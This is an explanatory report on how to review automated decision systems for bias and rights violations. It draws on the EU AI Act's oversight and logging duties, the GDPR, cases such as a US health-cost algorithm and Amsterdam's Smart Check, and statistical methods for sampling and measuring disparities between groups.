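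The designers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted.

The system predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147, and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A monitor that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

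Monitoring selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify. That difference was far too small given how much sicker they were, but an analyst who looked only at selection rates could have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

A drift alarm would not have gone off if the problem was there from the start. The search for similar patients would probably have failed too. Race was not an input, so changing it could not change a score, and patients with the same claims history would have received the same score. Biewer and colleagues say their method covers only unfairness that the system itself introduces, but much of the inequality here was already in the claims data.

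Doctors who considered patients one at a time did little better. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Checking the software's scores required a different outcome to compare them with. Once Obermeyer and colleagues had chosen chronic conditions, the check was easy to repeat. The manufacturer ran it on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

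### What people have to supply

A monitor that compares groups needs data on who belongs to each group. Amsterdam kept sex and nationality out of its model's inputs, but it still needed them to measure bias. An office that holds no such data has to collect or estimate it, which creates a privacy risk. FairMon's designers hope to add protections for the people whose data it uses. Even with the data, a monitor compares only the groups someone has listed, and nobody in Amsterdam had listed parents as a group.

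Every measure except the flag rate needs the true outcome, which may arrive late or never. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to link events that happen far apart in time. When the same team monitored COMPAS, the monitor had to allow two years to see whether each defendant reoffended.

Even with the looser guarantee, the benefits office would need about 1,530 pairs of sound claims to show that false positive rates differ between young and older people. To find that many, the city would have to establish whether roughly 1,900 claims from young people and 1,700 from older people were sound.

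Other facts never enter the record. A claimant may have missed an interview because she was in hospital, or because the letter went to her old address. The record shows only that she did not attend, so any software that reads it will treat her like someone who ignored the letter.

Finally, someone has to judge whether a difference is justified. Baumeister and colleagues use university admissions to show why. Suppose physics admits 60% of both men and women who apply, and law admits 20% of both. If 80 men and 20 women apply for physics, and 20 men and 80 women for law, the university admits 52 of the 100 men but only 28 of the 100 women. A monitor will raise an alarm if it compares all applicants, but not if it compares them within each department. Whoever sets up the monitor has to decide beforehand whether the choice of department legitimately explains the gap. The answer may depend on why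 law has so few places, or on what the university told girls about physics.

### Who is best placed to detect each failure

The table assumes that reviewers have access to the records they need and enough time to read them.

| Failure | Best placed | Why | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Software | It can compare every case with a baseline | Raise an alarm, but not establish the cause |
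| Disparity | Reviewer of aggregates | Someone must choose the groups, the measure and the acceptable gap | Keep the count and warn when the gap is too large |
| Proxy discrimination | Reviewer of aggregates | Someone must recognise what a neutral input stands for | Find the inputs that change a result |
| Wrong target | Reviewer of aggregates | The fault appears only against a measure other than the system's own target | Apply the new measure once someone has chosen it |
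| Missing legal basis | Reviewer of single cases | One file can be enough for a reviewer who knows the law | Check rules that someone has written into it |
| No notice or hearing | Affected person | She knows whether a letter came and whether anyone listened | List cases with no letter or reply on record |
| Privacy breach | Reviewer of single cases | Someone must judge whether the use of the data was lawful | Report any access that breaks written permissions |

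Even the people best placed to notice a failure can miss it. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that people may not know that an automated system is making decisions about them. A claimant who received no notice, for example, may learn of a decision only when her rent payment fails. A reviewer who checks only whether staff followed the procedure will miss that the procedure itself is unlawful, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

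A system can therefore flag its own bias for any disparity that someone has already defined. If the office supplies the groups, the outcomes and an acceptable gap, software will count cases faster and more reliably than a person reading files. It cannot flag bias where nobody has chosen the right comparison, as with the health algorithm, or where the breach depends on a fact that nobody recorded. It mostly cannot flag rights violations, because it can check whether a written rule was followed but cannot decide whether the rule is lawful or whether a claimant had a fair chance to answer.

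## Setting up the review: legal duties, records and people

A reviewer needs records to detect an unlawful payment hold and the authority to reverse it. The European Union's AI Act will require many organisations to provide both, but its main duties do not yet apply to welfare, hiring or credit systems. For now, offices set up reviews by choice or under older, more general laws.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

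The Act divides duties between the provider, the organisation that builds a system, and the deployer, the one that uses it on people. (Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own use, so it was both.) Most of the duties that matter for review concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts CV-sorting software, credit scoring and certain systems that control access to public services as high-risk, and the invented city's benefits system would almost certainly qualify. For a new system of that kind, the duties are:

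| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Build it so that people can understand, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26, use | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 27, rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Set out before first use who could suffer harm and what to do about it | 2 December 2027 |
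| 72, monitoring after sale | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report to national authorities within fixed deadlines | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for systems like the city's from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

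The legislators did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the starting date. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk start in December 2027, so the articles probably have nothing to apply to until then.

The Act will cover systems already on the market by the starting date only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on when the provider first sold the system, even if a customer buys it later. For example, a bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and stay outside these rules, provided that the provider first sold the same model before December 2027 and has not redesigned it. This gives the provider a reason to leave a biased design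 alone, since correcting it thoroughly could make the full set of duties apply. Whether reweighting a model or changing its cut-off counts as a significant change is debatable.

### What those duties give a reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret an output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely. The list covers supervising a running system but does not mention comparing results between groups. A city could meet every requirement without learning that it holds the payments of blameless young claimants twice as often as those of blameless older ones.

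The European Commission's *Article 26* matters more for the city itself. The city must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and tell claimants that a high-risk system helps decide their cases. It must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. Vague instructions will tend to produce vague monitoring, so the city should ask for better ones before signing the contract. The rule is easier for banks, which meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already sets.

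If the city has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products). The duty to suspend contradicts *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of an EU training course on data protection, which states that the Act does not oblige deployers to take measures themselves.

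Reviewers can take their first list of comparisons from the rights impact assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the deployer must set out which groups are likely to be affected, the harms they risk, the oversight arrangements and the response if a harm occurs, including a way to complain. The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes. Having to identify affected groups might have led Amsterdam to consider parents. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not an ordinary company that sorts job applications with AI.

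Providers can see patterns that no single customer can. If a system wrongly holds the payments of self-employed claimants, one small city may have four such cases and not suspect a fault, while the provider could find 200 across fifty cities. The duty, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which is weaker than requiring them to provide it, so the city and the provider should agree on data sharing in their contract. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules begin.

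The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a welfare system that discriminates by ethnic origin could qualify even if nobody is injured. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reviewer who holds a suspected breach until next month's committee meeting could therefore miss the deadline. Deployers must tell the provider immediately once they have identified a serious incident. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

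None of this obliges a deployer to measure disparities. The 2026 regulation permits deployers to use sensitive data to detect bias but specifies that this permission does not oblige them to do so. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but a fault that arises from how one city uses the system may never appear in that data.

### Laws that already apply

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Human-on-the-loop systems often make such decisions. A caseworker who could have lifted a hold but never saw it took no part in the decision, even if someone reviews it three months later.

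Article 22 allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A city could hardly rely on consent from someone who needs the money for rent, so it would have to find a law that permits automatic holds. For contract and consent, the article itself guarantees the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so anyone relying on its exact terms should check the current text.

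Article 22 may still apply even if a person signs each decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The EDPS similarly advises deployers to presume that a decision is automated if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Article 22 can help a claimant get her own hold lifted, but it does not require the city to compare her with anyone else.

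Other parts of the GDPR come closer to requiring review. Articles 25 and 32 oblige an organisation to manage the risks of processing personal data for as long as the processing lasts. In an example from *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a system's accuracy declines after release, and the organisation must improve the model or, where the risk is greatest, stop using it. Discrimination law also applies, whether or not a decision involves AI. These laws impose broad duties but do not specify how often to review a system or how many cases to read.

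In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them afterwards with periodic human review where feasible, train the people who operate them and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using any system that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The 2024 memorandum it replaced explicitly required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, while the current one refers more generally to civil rights law.

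M-25-21 does not bind state or city governments, banks, landlords or employers. Some states have rules of their own, but no general federal law requires a private American company to have people review its AI system's decisions. The company is still liable if those decisions are unlawfully discriminatory, which gives it a reason to check them. But liability may also discourage checking, because a written finding of bias could become evidence against the company.

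### What to record for each decision

The AI Act specifies little of what logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation, but it sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and any changes users make, and deciding who may read the logs.

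A useful standard is that someone who was not there should be able to reconstruct the decision a year later. For the benefits office, that requires at least the following:

| Record | What to store | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model, cut-off, written rules and any prompt in use that day | To know which system made the decision |
| Inputs | The values the system received, their source and date, and every database it opened | To spot wrong data and unlawful access |
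| Output | Score, result and any reasons or text the system produced | To compare the result with the evidence |
| Effect | When the hold began, what the city told the claimant and when | To judge the harm and whether she could respond |
| Human action | Who opened the case and when, what they changed and why | To separate the system's errors from the staff's |
| Reason for checking | A flag, a complaint or a random draw, and the chance of selection | To calculate error rates correctly |
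| Later outcome | What an investigation or appeal found, when, and on what evidence | To decide whether the output was right |

The office has to store the input values, not just a link to the database they came from. Suppose the tax office recorded the woman's income wrongly in March and corrected it in May. A reviewer who follows a link in June will see two matching figures and no reason for the hold. The reviewer may conclude that the model is faulty, when the error was in the tax data.

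Reviewers need the list of databases opened to detect violations that aren't visible in the result. If the log shows only the income figures, a hold based on an unlawfully opened medical file looks correct and lawful.

The record of human action should distinguish a caseworker who opened a hold and left it in place from one who never opened it. The claimant goes without her money in both cases, but the first suggests that the caseworker agreed with the system, while the second means that nobody looked. The log should also include claims that the system paid without flagging. Otherwise the office can't calculate even the flag rate for each group, because it doesn't know how many people the group contained.

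An auditor can test the log by drawing twenty old decisions at random and asking the technical staff to reproduce them. For a scoring system like Smart Check, the stored version and inputs should give the same score every time. A system that writes letters may produce different wording on each run, so the office has to keep a copy of each letter it sends. These tests are worth doing early. Amsterdam discovered only when journalists asked for the analysis that it could not reproduce its split between training and test data.

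Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months, under Article 26. Six months is too short for many reviews. The stricter of the two fairness monitors described earlier would need about that long to establish a difference between young and older claimants. If the office kept logs for only six months, it would start deleting the oldest cases when reviewers needed them. Appeals can take even longer. A better rule is to keep each record until the outcome is known, the time for appeal has passed and at least one review has covered the period.

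The duty also covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the provider runs the system on its own servers, the city may control very few of them, so the contract should give it the right to export complete records. Keeping detailed logs of claimants' income, addresses and appeals for a long time puts their privacy at risk. The office can reduce that risk by replacing names with codes, storing the key to the codes separately and recording who opens each file.

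### Measuring disparities when group data is sensitive

EU law restricts the data that reviewers need to compare ethnic groups, precisely because organisations could use it to discriminate.

The restriction covers only the GDPR's "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership, but not age, sex or nationality. The benefits office still needs an ordinary legal basis to compare young claimants with older ones, but it doesn't need special permission, and it probably already has their dates of birth.

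For the special categories, the 2026 regulation added Article 4a to the AI Act. It allows providers and deployers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could, for example, lead to unlawful discrimination. The article already applies, so a deployer has permission to look for bias well before most of its other duties begin. It must meet six conditions:

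- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
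- Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would work.

The condition on deletion could defeat its own purpose. If Amsterdam had been using data on ethnic origin and had deleted it after its successful test, it could not have seen the bias reverse in live use. An office should therefore state in its plan that it will treat a bias as corrected only after measuring the result on live cases. This reading seems consistent with the legal text, though no court has confirmed it.

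Collecting the data directly means surveying claimants. People can describe their own ethnic origin better than any official can, but some will refuse, and those who have had a bad experience with the city may be the most likely to refuse. The survey would then understate the disparity it was meant to find. Keeping the survey separate from the claim, and telling people that caseworkers will never see their answers, should reduce refusals.

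#### Estimating group membership

An office can instead estimate ethnic origin from other information, and a common American method combines surname with address. Suppose 60% of people with a claimant's surname belong to a minority, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If members of the minority are twice as likely as other people to live in her neighbourhood, the odds double to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance that she belongs to it. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

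Such estimates can distort a disparity in either direction. Take 1,000 claimants from the minority and 1,000 from the majority, and suppose the system holds 25% of claims from the minority and 12.5% of the rest. If the errors are random, each estimated group contains some people who belong in the other, and the difference shrinks:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Here a and b are the shares of wrongly assigned people in the two estimated groups. If both are 20%, the measured gap is 12.5 × 0.6, or 7.5 percentage points. An office that knows its error rates can reverse the calculation to recover the true gap.

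But errors in the group labels often depend on the same things as the decisions. Suppose the system holds 35% of claims from the north of the city and 10% from elsewhere, whoever makes them, and that 600 of the minority claimants and 100 of the majority claimants live in the north. The true hold rates are still 25% for minority claimants and 12.5% for majority claimants. But if the reviewer labels everyone in the north as minority and everyone else as majority, the measured rates are 35% and 10%. The measured gap is 25 points, twice the true gap, and the correction above would make it even larger.

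When the data needed to measure a disparity is missing, the safest response is to publish a range of estimates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) did this for the US tax authority, which does not record race. The paper estimated that the authority audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lowest estimate showed a serious problem.

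Estimating a sensitive trait does not avoid the legal restrictions either, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveals such a trait indirectly also falls into the special categories. An estimate of 75% is of no use for judging a single case, so reviewers should not see it in a claimant's file.

#### Letting the data holder do the analysis

The reviewers may not need to handle the sensitive data if another body already has it. The city could send the national statistics office a coded list of claims showing which ones the system held and what investigators found. The office would match the list with its own population data and return totals for each group. Statistics Netherlands supplied such totals for an examination of whether the Dutch student finance agency DUO's checks on student grants were biased against students with a migration background.

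This method uses better data than surnames provide, and caseworkers never learn anyone's origin. But reviewers see only totals, so if the table shows twice as many wrongful holds in one group, they can't pull those files to find out why. A table that lists three women of a particular origin may also identify them, and subtracting one table from another published a week later can reveal one person's result. Statistics offices therefore suppress small numbers, which hides results for combinations of traits such as sex and migration background.

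For ethnic origin, analysis by a statistics office seems the best choice where it is available, and a voluntary survey is the alternative. Estimates from names and addresses are most useful for deciding whether either is worth doing. For age and sex, the office can use the data it has.

### Checking cases that the system did not flag

Even when the city knows everyone's group, it still has to find out which decisions were wrong. If it investigates only the claims its system holds, it learns which holds were mistaken but not which faulty claims it paid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get an outcome label.

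The hidden cases differ by setting. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. In both settings, the missing outcomes include those of people the system may have wronged, so complaints and error counts based on the accepted cases will look reassuring.

Missing labels also affect later versions of a system. Suppose the city's model misses faults in claims from self-employed people. Nobody investigates those claims, so the records show no faults in them. A new model trained on these records will rate self-employed claimants as low risk and flag other people instead, who will then face more investigations.

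The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged claims. In the invented office, the system paid 750 claims from people under 30 and 875 from older people. If the city checks one in five from each group, on average it will find 10 faulty claims among the 150 from people under 30 and 5 among the 175 from older people. Each checked claim represents five, so the city multiplies these counts by five and estimates that it paid 50 faulty claims from people under 30 and 25 from older people, which are the true figures in the example.

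An analyst can easily forget the multiplication when all the investigations sit in one database. The analyst would then count 150 faulty claims from young people that the system caught and only 10 that it missed, and would report a false negative rate of 6% instead of the true 25%. The false positive rate for young people would be too high, at 42% instead of 12.5%. The log therefore has to record how each case came to be checked and how likely it was to be selected.

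Random checks are unpleasant, and almost everyone who undergoes them has done nothing wrong. A city that inspects their homes or stops their rent money during the check would cause the harm it wants to prevent. It can limit the burden by paying the claim as usual and examining only papers it already holds. But a lighter check finds fewer faults, which makes the system look better at catching them than it is. Putting some flagged claims through the same light check gives a fairer comparison, especially if the investigators do not know which claims the system flagged.

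Some decisions are too serious for random experiments. A court can't release dangerous defendants just to complete its data. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release far more defendants than others. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the lenient judges' records show what happened to defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained. Replacing many decision-makers with one automated system that uses a single cut-off has the disadvantage of removing this variation.

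The number of unflagged cases the office needs to check depends on how rare the faults are and how small a difference it wants to detect. Even a small random sample gives it some evidence about errors it would not otherwise see.

### Who should do the reviewing

Good records are of little use to a reviewer who can't act on them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An auditor can look for evidence of each of these four conditions.

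**Power to intervene.** The EDPS describes how Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. To check whether reviewers in the benefits office can intervene, the auditor can ask one to correct a hold that everyone agrees is wrong and time how long the money takes to reach the claimant. A reviewer who studies totals needs a different power, since there may be no single decision to reverse. The auditor should ask who must respond to this reviewer's findings, by what date, and who can pause the system if nobody does.

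To test whether reviewers can get the information they need, the auditor can give one of them several past decisions and ask which version of the system made them, what data it used and what the claimant was told. The reviewer should have only her normal access and time. If she has to ask the system's developers for every answer, they control what she can find.

**Agency.** A reviewer may have formal authority but not feel able to use it. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The auditor should find out what happened to the last few reviewers who overruled the system or recommended stopping it, and should talk to reviewers without their managers present. If no one has ever done either, that is a warning sign, though it could also mean that the system works well.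 Exhaustion matters too, so the auditor should check working hours and caseloads.

A reviewer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she has to want to find faults. No test can establish what someone intends, but the auditor can read the reviewer's job description, targets and bonus scheme. A reviewer who is rewarded for the money the office recovers from claimants has a reason to leave doubtful holds in place, and one whose promotion depends on the AI project's success has a reason to keep bad news out of the report.

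The AI Act partly covers these conditions. Articles 14 and 26 provide for authority, information, training and support, and they touch on agency by mentioning automation bias, but they do not mention the overseer's intentions or incentives. They also do not require overseers to be independent of the team that runs the system, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

Making the reviewers independent is still worthwhile. The manager who proposed the system, defended its budget and promised the city council savings should not decide whether the reviewers' findings are serious. The GDPR's data protection officer is a model. An employer may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. People who review AI systems could have the same protections, and a right to send findings to the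 council. Secrecy can undermine independence as much as a reporting line can. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help examine Ofqual's algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Complete outsiders may not understand what they are reading. A statistician might treat it as an anomaly when a self-employed cleaner's income doubles in December and falls to nothing in January, but a caseworker knows that this can happen and that neither figure suggests fraud. The reviewer of single cases also needs enough legal knowledge to recognise an unlawful procedure. Few people have these skills and can also analyse error rates, so a small team drawn from casework, law and statistics is more realistic than a single expert. The caseworker can come from another district so that they aren't judging their own office.

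The 2026 regulation weakened the AI Act's duty on staff knowledge. Organisations must now "take measures to support" AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. An office that wants competent reviewers will have to set its own, higher standard for training.

Even a well-qualified team lacks some facts. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* recommends combining logs with the knowledge of people who operate the system and people it may affect. In the benefits office, a reviewer could telephone a few claimants in each batch and ask what happened after the hold. The log shows that the city sent one claimant a letter on 3 March, but the reviewer would have to ask her to learn that it arrived after the deadline for replying.

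## How many cases to review, and which

A review team can examine only a small part of what a busy system produces, so it has to choose how many cases to review and how to pick them. The number depends on what the team is looking for. To show a difference between two groups, it may need hundreds or thousands of people in each. One case can prove a breach of somebody's rights, but the team may have to read thousands to find it.

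### Telling a gap from chance

In Amsterdam's pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the Smart Check model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man. Suppose 800 of the applicants were men and 800 were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A model that treated the sexes alike could produce that difference of 18 people by chance.

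To judge how likely that is, analysts compare the gap with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one batch of applicants to the next:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the rate for both groups together (11.1%), and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The standard error is 1.57 percentage points, so the gap of 2.2 points is 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. By convention, a gap is "statistically significant" only if chance would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time, which requires at least 1.96 standard errors, so this gap is not significant. The 95% range for the true gap runs from −0.9 to 5.3 points. On these assumptions, women may have faced no extra risk, or a risk about 50% higher than men's.

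The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 10%. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men and 24.4% of women, the same relative gap would be 2.1 standard errors and would pass the test. The gap passes when the rate for men is above about 18%. Lighthouse Reports published the pilot's counts with its analysis, and putting those into the formula would give a firm answer.

A gap that fails the test may still be real. The chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size is called its power, and with 800 people in each group the power to detect this gap is only about 29%. A city with a model this biased would miss the bias seven times out of ten. A team can avoid that by working out the sample size beforehand. For a power of 80%, it needs:

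n per group = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Wrongly flagged, group A | Wrongly flagged, group B | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 3,200 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. In the Amsterdam example, that means about 6,400 applications in all. If the pilot's 1,600 applications arrived over three months, collecting 6,400 would take a year, which is the extra time the pilot's manager wanted.

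The formula counts only the people to whom the measure applies. For example, a comparison of false negative rates uses only faulty claims, so if one claim in ten is faulty, the team needs known outcomes for ten times as many claims as the formula gives.

When the range for a gap includes the office's limit, the verdict should be "undecided", because a pass or a fail would be fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) checked whether verdicts changed when the same model ran under different numerical settings, such as lower precision. Six of the 17 verdicts whose range included the five-point limit changed, while none of the 43 whose range excluded it did.

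### How many files to read for a rare violation

Suppose that in one decision in 1,000 the system uses a medical file that the city had no right to open. A team that reviews n randomly chosen cases has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of seeing at least one of these decisions. That chance is 95% with 3,000 cases and 26% with 300.

If reviewers find no violations in 300 cases, the true rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if n cases contain no violations, the rate is probably below 3/n. For a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate below 1% could still mean almost 1,000 violations. Reviewers who report finding no violations in 300 cases should give that figure too.

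These sums assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise half, the team needs twice as many cases.

Finding one violation in 3,000 cases proves that the system can commit it, but is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 540 to 1 in 118,000. After finding one, the team should usually switch from sampling cases to searching the log for others like it. For example, once the team knows that the system has opened a medical file, the technical staff can search the whole log for every other time it did so. This only works for violations that leave a trace in the log. Reviewers still have to read cases to find violations such as an unfair hearing or a misleading letter.

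### Random, stratified and targeted samples

A team can find more violations by reviewing the cases where it expects them. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a year and the team can read 600. The team considers 1,000 of them risky, perhaps because the claimant is self-employed or a letter came back undelivered. Unknown to the team, 40 of those 1,000 involve a violation, and so do 9 of the other 9,000.

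| Sample | Violations found, on average | Evidence about the other 9,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random from all decisions | 3 | About 540 cases |
| 600 at random from the risky ones | 24 | None |
| 400 from the risky ones, 200 from the rest | 16 | 200 cases |

Targeting finds eight times as many violations as a purely random sample, so more people get their money back. But the results misrepresent the system unless the team corrects for how it chose the cases. In the mixed sample, 16 violations in 600 cases is a rate of 2.7%, more than five times the true rate of 0.49%.

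The team can correct this as it did for unflagged claims, by weighting each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of selection. A risky decision had a 400 in 1,000 chance, so it counts as 2.5. Each of the others had a 200 in 9,000 chance and counts as 45. Over many repetitions, the team would find an average of 16 violations among the reviewed risky decisions and 0.2 among the other reviewed decisions. Its estimate would average 16 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 45 = 49, the correct total.

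The 0.2 violations is an average, though, and in any single year the team will probably find none among the 200 and estimate a total of 40. If it finds one, the estimate jumps to 85. Large weights always make estimates jump like this, so a team that wants a steadier estimate has to read more of the ordinary cases.

Those 200 cases are still the team's best evidence about ordinary decisions. If they are all clean, the violation rate among ordinary decisions is probably below 1.5%, which could mean as many as 135 violations, over three times the number among the risky decisions. A team that read only risky cases could easily believe, with no evidence, that it had found most of the violations.

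A list of risky cases also reflects the faults that people already know about. If reviewers check only the cases on the list, they find more of the same faults, which seems to confirm the list (a version of the selective labels problem). *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, a Dutch commission's advice on choosing welfare recipients for re-examination, recommends combining several methods, including profiles drawn up by experts and random samples, to counter tunnel vision and feedback loops. The same reasoning applies to choosing an AI system's decisions for review. A random sample also tests the list, which is useless if ordinary cases contain violations about as often as risky ones.

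The sample has to be random in practice, so a computer should draw it from the complete log, and the team should keep the program and its starting number so that an auditor can repeat the draw. Taking the first 200 files on a Monday, or letting the system's manager choose, does not make the sample random.

A stratified sample divides the cases into groups beforehand and draws a set number from each. This is useful for comparing a small group with a large one. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of claimants, the team can check 1,600 claims, and the error rate is about 10% in both groups. A simple random sample would include about 160 claims from the minority, and the standard error of the difference between the groups' error rates would be 2.5 percentage points. Drawing 800 claims from each group reduces it to 1.5 points. The team would have to check about 4,400 claims to get the same precision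 from a simple random sample. To estimate the error rate for all claimants from the stratified sample, the team has to weight each group's rate by its true share of claimants.

### Totals that hide a gap

Even a large, well-drawn sample can mislead if the team adds up the wrong cases. Suppose an employer uses AI to choose applicants for two jobs:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected |
|---|---|---|
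| Job 1 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The totals match exactly, but in job 1 group X's selection rate is half of group Y's, a gap of 1.98 standard errors. That counts as adverse impact under the American four-fifths rule combined with the usual significance test. In job 2 the gap favours group X but is only 1.4 standard errors. The better odds in job 2 don't help a member of group X who wanted job 1.

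In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in live data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play short online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. The records cover almost 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the software recommended 58% of applicants per position. The researchers counted applicants it did not recommend as rejected, though they could not see whom the employers hired.

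The company tried to remove bias from each model it produced, and its own researchers had published pooled results that gave no cause for concern. The pooled figures in the new study also look reassuring. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, above the four-fifths (80%) limit.

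Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

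*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes an explanation from Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, that a model might select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. The published figures seem to fit dilution better than this kind of cancellation. Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Most positions stayed within the limit, and they outweighed the rest in the totals.

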